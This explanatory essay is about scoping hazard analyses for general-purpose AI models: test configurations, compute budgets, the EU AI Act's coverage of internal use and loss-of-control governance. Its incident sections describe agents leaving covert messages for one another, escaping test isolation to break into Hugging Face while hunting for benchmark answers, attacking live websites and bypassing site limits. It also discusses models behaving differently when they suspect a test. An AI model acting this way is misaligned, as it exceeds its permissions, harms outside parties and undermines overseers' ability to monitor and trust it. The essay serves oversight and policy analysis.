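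The Preparedness Framework could not have stopped this release. It applies when a new or updated model has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and a model that flatters people more is no better able to help someone build a weapon. The harm fell under another policy, the company's Model Spec, which already ruled out sycophancy, but the company had no test to enforce that policy before release.

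In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. However, emotional reliance still met none of the thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework.

### Is the narrow focus justified?

Severity rules tend to exclude harms that are gradual, spread over many people or hard to measure. Critics of the rules can cite the GPT-4o update as an example of such harm. Developers can reasonably reply that testing for one biological threshold takes specialist knowledge and sometimes laboratory studies, and that a company that tried to test for every harm as thoroughly would do all of it badly. Anthropic similarly says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

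That reply justifies reserving the most demanding procedures for a short list of harms, but not limiting the whole hazard analysis to that list. The companies do not quite claim otherwise. OpenAI refers to its wider safety work, including research on emotional well-being, and Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

How well these other policies cover the rest depends on what they regulate. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model. This is a sensible defence against fraud or political propaganda, but it doesn't protect the woman with the chatbot, who has broken no rule. Her case calls for a standard for the product's own behaviour, a test against that standard before release, and someone with the authority to delay the release if the model fails. In April 2025 OpenAI had such a standard but did not test for it. An analyst who reads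 that a harm is "covered by other policies" should ask for all three.

Difficulty of measurement is also a weaker reason to exclude a harm than it first appears. Google already studies manipulation with human participants, and Bean and colleagues' trial found a failure in medical advice that neither exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted. A study of emotional dependence would have to follow people for months, which is slower and more expensive than running an automated benchmark. A company that tracks only the harms it can already measure has little reason to pay for such a study.

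## Choosing the tools, users and surroundings to assume

An analyst who has chosen a harm to study still has to test the model in a particular setting. Every test involves assumptions about the tools, the instructions, the limit on computing power and the user, even if nobody writes them down. The provider of a general-purpose model has to choose these settings before most customers have built anything, whereas the maker of a finished product can copy them from the product.

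Suppose a provider is about to release a model that customers may connect to six tools: web search, a program that runs code, a firm's files, email, payments, and a memory of earlier conversations. Each tool can be on or off, so there are 2⁶ = 64 sets of tools. Three kinds of user and three computing budgets bring the total to 576 configurations. If each took two working days to test, one team would need about five years.

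### The Code's rule

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in the EU Code applies to models, not AI systems. But under its second recital, signatories should consider the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The stated reason is that these factors influence the model's effects, including how well safeguards work. For example, asking a person to confirm each payment is a useful safeguard in a chat window, but not in software that runs overnight with nobody watching.

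Appendix 1.3 then lists possible sources of risk in three groups. The refund assistant from the online shop shows how they combine.

| Group | Entries | Examples in the Code | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | 14 | Long-term planning, using tools, recognising an evaluation | It can read an order and work out a refund |
| Propensities (what the model tends to do) | 10 | Inventing facts, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance | It tends to believe customers who claim to be staff |
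| Affordances (what the setting lets the model do) and other context | 13 | Access to tools, degree of autonomy, number of users | It can pay up to €200 without approval |

The shop loses money to a fake staff member only if all three are present. The model's provider can work on the first two, while the shop controls the third. An analyst can use the appendix as a checklist, which Gipiškis and colleagues recommend to reduce the chance of overlooking a risk. They warn that their catalogue is incomplete, and the Code also describes its list as non-exhaustive.

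The actual testing requirement is in Appendix 3.2. It concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the full range of what it can do. A provider has to match two things, the means of the people who might misuse the model and the context in which customers will probably use it. In practice this takes three steps:

1. The provider takes a risk scenario it has written, identifies who would misuse the model in it, and makes sure its testers can get at least as much out of the model as those people could.
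2. It lists the integrations that it plans or is considering for the model, and tests with equivalent tools and scaffolding.
3. It adds integrations that are already in use with similar models, if it knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model.

Suppose the provider plans to offer tools for search, code and files, and has considered email but postponed it. A rival's comparable model already makes payments inside customers' products. The second step includes search, code, files and email, because the Code counts integrations that are merely under consideration. The third step adds payments, unless the provider can rule them out. It might do so if its own servers run every tool and offer no payment service, but it could not if it published the weights. With payments included, there are five tools and 32 possible sets of them, counting the empty set.

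The rule excludes memory only because the provider has not heard of anyone using it. The words "if such integrations are known" weaken the rule, because a provider that never looks at what customers build will know of very few integrations. An analyst loses little by keeping memory on the list, since reasoning about each scenario soon shows which tools matter.

The rule is also vague about the skill and resources of people who might misuse the model. For protecting model weights against theft, the Code describes outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 3.2 gives no such figures for misusers, so a provider can assume an amateur with a few hours and run a correspondingly mild test. The analysis should therefore state the assumed skill, time and money as numbers that a reviewer can question.

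The Code lists scaffolding and tool access as examples of the expected context, but not the people using the model. An analyst should add them, because participants in Bean and colleagues' study got much worse results with the models than the same models did alone, even though the tools were the same.

### From 64 sets to a few bounding cases

Engineers often deal with a large range of conditions by analysing a bounding case, a condition at least as severe as all the others it represents. If a bridge can carry a full line of loaded lorries in a high wind, they don't need to check it for every lighter load.

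To apply this to the model, the analyst starts from one scenario, for example "the assistant emails a client's confidential file to an outsider".

1. Remove the sets in which the scenario cannot happen. It requires both files and email, so 16 of the 64 sets remain.
2. Ask which other tools make it more likely. Web search can bring in a page with a hidden instruction, so the analyst keeps only the 8 sets with search.
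3. Deal with the tools whose effect is unclear. Code, payments and memory might matter, so the analyst tests once with all three on and once with all three off.
4. Choose the user and the budget. The person at the keyboard is an ordinary employee, and the outsider who wrote the page never talks to the assistant. The budget is the largest one that customers are likely to pay for.

This leaves two configurations for the scenario. Five scenarios with two configurations each would take 20 working days, the minimum the Code suggests for testing most systemic risks. The Code also requires that testers have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. That version is the bounding case for what the model can do, and the version customers will get is used to check whether the safeguards work.

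A seventh tool would double the number of sets to 128, but the analyst would need to revisit only the scenarios that the new tool could affect.

### When removing a tool makes things worse

A bounding case works only if the analyst knows which extreme is worse. More load is usually worse for a bridge, but wind lifts a light roof more easily than one weighed down by snow. Engineers therefore check that a roof can withstand strong wind when it carries little weight, as well as heavy snow.

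Tools can work like the snow. Suppose a solicitor asks the model for court decisions that support an argument. With web search, the model can find and link to real decisions, but without it, the model has only what it retained from training and may invent a decision that sounds right. The Code's list of propensities includes this tendency to make things up and obscure where information came from. An analyst who tested the model only with every tool switched on could easily miss this tendency. But search also made the leak of the confidential file more likely, so neither setting is the worst for both scenarios.

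An analyst can look for such reversals by testing the full set of tools, no tools, and the six sets with one tool missing. These eight tests take 16 days and can still miss the worst case. Suppose that either web search or the firm's files would be enough to supply real decisions, and that an invented decision does most damage when the assistant emails the finished letter to the court without anyone reading it. The dangerous sets then have search off, files off and email on. Eight of the 64 sets meet these conditions, and the tests include none of them. An analyst who starts from the scenario can find these sets by asking where the model would get its sources and who would check them. It makes sense to run the tests as well, since they may reveal an effect that nobody thought of.

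A smaller computing budget can be worse too. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through switching a customer's insurance may have cancelled the old policy without buying the new one.

### How far scaffolding moves the score

Several recent experiments measure how much the choice of configuration matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace planned for each model to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 attempts. The simplest scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third requires the model to write a plan before using any tools.

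The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst scaffold on the 86 harder questions, for four of the models.

| Model | Failed attempts counted as wrong | Attempts affected by a software defect left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

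Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the two structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. A provider therefore can't assume that scaffolding will matter less for its next model.

The simplest scaffold came with a different web tool and no text editor, so the 28 points are not purely an effect of scaffolding. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, whereas most customers would turn it on for hard tasks. The experiment is good evidence that configuration matters, but the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

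An older result shows how a gap of this size can change a safety decision. Starace, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real programming problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 50%, the testers' level of effort would have determined whether the model crossed it.

Scores on safety benchmarks may depend less on the scaffold. Starace cites a study by Gringras (2026) that tested six models in four deployment configurations, with 62,808 results, and found that scaffolding had only small effects on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. This is some reason to reuse such scores across products, but it is little evidence about an agent with access to payments, because the scaffold also determines what that agent can do.

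### How far the computing budget moves it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how computing power affects test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far higher token limits than usual. For the main experiment, they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the limit was 5 million tokens, 78 times the usual 64,000. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and could submit answers repeatedly. In one of the experiment's two versions, they were told whether each answer was correct.

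Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work, with smaller gains on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally gained more from a large budget, so a test with a small fixed budget understates their capabilities more than those of older models. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and regard their results as a lower bound.

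They recommend reporting capability as a curve over different budgets instead of a single score. This fits the Code's rule well, because the analyst can read off the capability at a particular misuser's budget, whether that person has little money or plenty.

The upper end is expensive to measure. One of the cybersecurity benchmarks had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the complete test could cost:

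71 × 5 × 50 × $5 = $88,750.

At a cost of at most $250 per attempt, a misuser could attempt one task 50 times for no more than $12,500. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A tester who made five attempts at the same task would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a success. Matching a misuser's means therefore includes making as many attempts as the misuser could afford, or at least calculating how more attempts would change the chance of success.

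The scaffold affects this calculation because it changes the cost of an attempt. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with five models on one software task and found that running costs depended more on the scaffold than on how the model connected to its tools. The result covers only one task, but it suggests that a tester should not estimate a misuser's costs from a wasteful scaffold.

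It can be hard to tell which part of a configuration produced an improvement. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that better scaffolds raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, but the scaffolds with higher average scores also used more computation. The scaffolds may have helped directly or by leading the model to think for longer. Some of the extra computation may also be a result of success, because a model that gets further has more to do.

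More computing power does not always help, either. The two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had six days for their experiments and used only part of the computing resources available. Expert reviewers mainly criticised the agents' choice of experiments and judgement about data, rather than how many experiments they ran. For a scenario about automated research, a tester might therefore learn more by improving the scaffold or adding a human expert than by adding computing power.

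### Models that suspect a test

Even with the right tools and budget, a test can be a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently in it. The Code requires "external validity", meaning that results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, and suggests that providers document how the test environment differs from the real one. Models may now consider whether they are being tested, and this difference is hard to remove. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on tests of new models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

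A model that considers this possibility may still decide that the situation is real, or may behave the same either way. The figure shows how often the question arose, not how often it changed the outcome. Conversely, a model that does not mention the possibility may still be able to recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined models' tendency to distinguish tests from real use separately from their ability to do so. UK AISI found that every model it tested, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, could reliably tell the test scenarios from real deployment data when asked. Testers who rewrite a scenario until the model stops mentioning that it may be a test have not shown that the model believes it is real.

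In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for effects of test awareness on behaviour. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of transcripts (compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models) they linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An analyst needs both estimates to decide how far to trust the audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does list as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

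Two experiments measured the effect and got quite different results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden or dishonest shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

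*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. An agent might, for instance, think a warning is an obstacle that the testers want it to overcome.

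Fable 5.2 behaved better when it knew about the test, and OpenAI's models behaved worse in tests than outside them, so an analyst cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every score. How much awareness matters depends on what the test is meant to establish. A model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is less informative, since the model may have held back. If the model suspected a test, good behaviour is also weak evidence, but bad behaviour should still be taken seriously. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends this after a case in which a model reasoned that the real people it was targeting were simulated.

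Making a test more realistic has its own risks. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that when AISI gave agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, some agents used it to act against real people.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by basing the assumed surroundings on actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and see how the new model responds in the same situations. Because the requests come from real customers, with their own habits and omissions, the analyst does not have to invent a typical user.

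Outside evaluators can rarely check such results because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to private conversations. Past conversations also show only what customers did with the tools they had then. If the provider in the example adds payments for the first time, it will have no earlier payments to replay and will have to build its payment tests from scenarios.

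## Covering training, testing and use inside the company

Testing an AI agent also means using it. The agent has tools and acts on real computers, and if one of those computers is connected to an outside network, the agent can affect people outside the company months before it has any customers. A hazard analysis that starts at public release leaves out these tests and their effects.

Starting the hazard analysis late adds little risk for the infusion pump, because a prototype on a workbench can give an engineer a shock but can't overdose a patient until someone takes it to a ward. A general-purpose model can do damage while it is still inside the company. Its developer also has a reason to run it at its most dangerous before release, because testers looking for the limits of its abilities use the version with the fewest safeguards.

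Developers are usually also the first to use their best models. Pistillo (2026), in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that in early 2026 the strongest internal models were on average about two months ahead of the strongest public ones. Employees may have these models write code or help train and test the next model, so a fault at this stage can end up in a later product. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, its threshold for misaligned systems will matter most inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

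### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software flaws. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, but the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the benchmark's answers there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published in August, attributes most of the activity to "Internal Model 1", a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part.

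The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal and into four accounts on four online services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

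The behaviour began in training, two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down, and the security team starts repairs |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents restore their message board |
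| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the intrusion public |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the activity, and the company connects it with Hugging Face |

A hazard analysis that began with the July tests would have missed the notes from May. One that waited for a release date would never have started, because Internal Model 1 had no release date. Some people at OpenAI saw early signs, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

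The boundary assumption that a test's effects stay inside the test failed, and other omissions were tolerable only as long as it held. OpenAI ran the tests without its production filters, which would have hidden the models' full abilities. It also ran them without the monitors that read models' written reasoning, although it already used these in many training runs and for most internal coding work. OpenAI later found that the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. It also estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is weaker evidence about what the July version would have caught.

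The design of the benchmark also contributed. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier approaches as they spent more effort on it. An analyst can find this cause only if the system under study includes the tasks, the grading and the rule for stopping, as well as the model and its isolation.

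Since the incident, OpenAI has deactivated Internal Model 1 and begun training models to recognise a broken task and stop safely. It is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a warning, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

### Claude on live websites

Anthropic's incidents in the summer of 2026 involved a simpler mistake. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts four such incidents, all in evaluations that the same outside partner built. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

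The false information explains only part of this behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Giving a model accurate information about its surroundings is therefore not enough of a safeguard. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

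Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases, some of them outside testing. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the summer. Outsiders have little basis for checking that rating because Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request.

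OpenAI assumed its isolation would hold. In the summer, Anthropic's testers believed there was no internet connection at all. In the October cases, isolation did not have to fail, because Claude could already reach live websites and the remaining protection was that it would respect the sites' limits. An analyst should therefore check that the isolation exists and can withstand the particular model under test, and consider what the model might do with the access it is supposed to have.

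Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by pausing some training, pausing external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly pausing its own tests of those models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

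That last measure protects website owners but makes the tests less like real use. It also leaves a gap, because the October report covers internal use as well as evaluations, and an employee who asks Claude to collect data from the web may still need live access. An analysis that widened its boundary only enough to include formal tests would miss such use.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

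Suppose an American developer gives 50 engineers in its Dublin office an unreleased coding agent built on a general-purpose model. The AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies. Pistillo examines four ways in which Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, could cover the agent.

| Part of Article 2(1) | Argument for covering the Dublin agent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | The definition includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU | It mentions AI systems, not models |
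| Providers "placing on the market" | The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give use "for internal processes" as an example | It stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" |
| Deployers in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority | The user has to be established or located in the EU |
| Output used in the EU | Staff in Dublin may use results from a system that runs in America | It depends on the output reaching the EU |

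Putting into service is the most convincing of these grounds for the agent, because it rests on the Act's own definition and does not require an unusual reading of "market". However, it does not by itself cover the model inside the agent, and the duties on systemic risk apply to models. Pistillo uses Recital 97 to cover the model. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A coding agent is a system because it needs tools and an interface, so its model would also come under the Act.

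Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would still apply to internal systems that run on narrower and usually less capable models. The law would then regulate the weaker technology more strictly than the stronger.

Recital 97 also makes an exception to the duties for models when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. A tool that tidies up meeting notes would probably qualify. An agent that writes the code for the company's next commercial model probably would not, but the company could argue that the agent is not essential because its engineers could write the code themselves.

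### The research exemption

Three provisions limit how far the Act applies inside a company. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed" and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.

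Pistillo spends the most time on Article 2(6), because a developer could invoke it for an agent that does AI research full-time. Its words "specifically" and "sole" seem to rule out a general coding agent that researchers happen to use. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which comes under the Act once the resulting system is in service.

The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which separates them by scale and purpose. Scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, whereas product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study whether safety training removes it would count as scientific research, while an agent's work on using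 the company's chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented research.

The analogy is weakest on scale. As Pistillo concedes, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and the EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research without a limit on size. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a company can publish a new training method as science and then use it in its next product. The narrow reading is probably still right for the Dublin agent, whatever a court decides about science, because the engineers also use the agent for ordinary product work and the exemption requires a single purpose.

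Article 2(8) matters more for hazard analysis. Pistillo reads it as exempting work done before any deployment, internal or external, although exactly which activities count remains unclear. The Act would then apply once the engineers in Dublin start using the agent, but arguably not while the company trains and tests it. The Hugging Face incident, the most serious known incident of this kind, occurred during testing, so it could fall outside the Act even if the Act is interpreted broadly to cover internal use.

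### Lifecycle duties and SB 53

The EU Code of Practice starts earlier for models that the Act covers. Its opening recital requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model lifecycle, including development before release. The Code's glossary counts a signatory's own use of a model as "use". Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with development or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to describe how the model has been used, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

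Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. They determine how early a provider must begin with a covered model, not whether a model is covered. Suppose a company trains two similar models in the spring, releases one in September and keeps the other for research. It had duties for the first model throughout the spring but, on a narrow reading of the Act, never had any for the second. Since the company may not know in April which model it will release, the practical solution is to analyse both from the start as if they were going to market.

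California's SB 53 is clearer. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, so they can't wait until release to do so. The obligation covers only catastrophic risk, and the reported damage at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold, though an analyst could reasonably treat the incident as a warning of something worse. A developer has only a weak argument that testing a model is not "using" it when the test gives an agent tools and lets it run for days.

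### Which internal models Anthropic reports on

Anthropic commits in its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, and includes every model publicly available on that date. It includes an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those from models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the reports cover any internal model the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

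If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days, rather than wait for the next Risk Report. That report must then explain how the company decided to deploy such models internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The 30-day period starts when Anthropic makes its determination, not when employees first use the model. If employees start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic reaches its determination on 20 April, the analysis is due by 20 May, after 80 days of use. The policy sets no limit on the 50 days before the determination. A model that exists only in training runs and tests may not count as internally deployed, in which case the period never starts.

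The criterion also omits chemical and biological weapons. An internal model that was much better at such weapons work than any public model would not qualify for that reason alone. The omission is partly reasonable because employees are few and outsiders have no access. But it assumes that the weights stay inside the company, so an analyst who adopts the same criterion should state that assumption in writing.

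### OpenAI's starting point since August 2026

Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their training by reinforcement learning. The monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which a model had tools. In its post of 18 August on pacing development, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the requirement covers every use with tools.

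The starting point therefore depends on what a model can do and what it has access to, rather than on its release. In the same post, OpenAI announced stricter isolation for research environments and a plan to extend the Preparedness Framework across training and deployment. It had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, but in its post it named that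 incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Together these steps can take an hour, in which an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions and a hundred such agents take 36,000. An hour is far shorter than the eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's own alert, but it may be too long to prevent harm that a few actions can cause.

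The rule also depends on knowing how capable a model is, but a developer learns this partly from the tests that need monitoring. A cautious developer could use the model's planned size as a provisional guide. That would have worked for Internal Model 1, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because it harmed outsiders without ever having a release date, Internal Model 1 is a useful case for comparing the rules.

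| Rule | Would it cover the July tests of Internal Model 1? |
|---|---|
| The AI Act, as Pistillo reads it | Probably not, because testing comes before the model enters service |
| The Code's lifecycle duties | Only if the Act covers the model, though they could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| California's SB 53 | Probably, if a test counts as internal use, but only for catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, had the model been Anthropic's | Only if it counted as internally deployed and significantly riskier than earlier models |
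| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before August | Safeguards during development only if it reached a Critical threshold |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule since August | Yes |

The only clear "yes" comes from a rule that OpenAI wrote after the incident and can change on its own.

### A boundary around the developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) drew the system boundary around the whole organisation of an AI developer, a wider boundary than any of these rules sets. Their scenario, written in June 2026, is set in an invented but typical company where a coding agent can change the code and infrastructure. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm.

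The company in the scenario logs and monitors its agents, normally requires a person to review their code, restricts what they can run and investigates reports of odd behaviour. Carlucci and colleagues used three methods to work out what could still go wrong.

| Method | What the analyst examines | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | A written description of how the organisation should work | Published frameworks leave responsibilities and feedback that outsiders can't verify |
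| STPA | The control structure and its unsafe control actions | Delays can make a correct intervention ineffective |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Variation in everyday work | Routine practice can gradually weaken the calibration and independence of safeguards |

They rejected the usual alternatives. Numerical risk models need past cases, and no catastrophic loss of control has occurred. Fault trees and similar methods trace an accident back to a failed part and a clear triggering event, but a gradual loss of control may have neither.

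No developer publishes the kind of document that STECA needs, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and from system cards, risk reports and legislation. They turned it into a 21-row model of the control structure and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. They then compared the requirements that followed from this model with operational research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative disclosures. They marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and treated each unknown as something a developer should disclose.

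The public record is fairly detailed on monitoring and enforcement. The gaps there mostly concern quantities, such as whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for the speed of the agents, or whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of changes. The record is much thinner on who makes the rules, where three patterns stand out:

- **Actions without a named person or body.** The documents do not name who maintains the access policy, who assesses catastrophic risk and prepares the quarterly summaries, who can pause or restrict a deployment, or who reports incidents. The assessment and the summaries are legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to verify them.
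- **Enforcement without a named author.** The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and restricted environments, but not who writes the policy behind each one. A reviewer may approve a hundred small exceptions separately while nobody looks at their combined effect.
- **Authority in one direction.** One named controller may expand a deployment temporarily before an audit. The documents name no counterpart who may reduce it.

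These are gaps in what companies publish, and a company may well have filled them internally. The number 50 also does not measure danger. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Combining several companies' documents may also hide gaps, because a safeguard that only one company describes can fill a row for all of them.

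The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to think that these gaps are not just an artefact of what gets published. One of the gaps was the authority to pause, and after the incident OpenAI set out to clarify who can stop a run. One of the paper's eight STPA hazards is that safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. OpenAI's July tests came close to this, because a highly capable model was running under reduced safeguards. A single incident at one company can't validate the other gaps, but it is a reason to ask about governance as well as the model.

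### Leaving society outside

Carlucci and colleagues put society outside their boundary, treating it as a higher-level system that the developer's outputs affect. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses intellectual property, while society faces the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous model. They argue that mixing these levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield requirements anyone could act on, but admit that taking the developer's point of view seems to understate the stakes.

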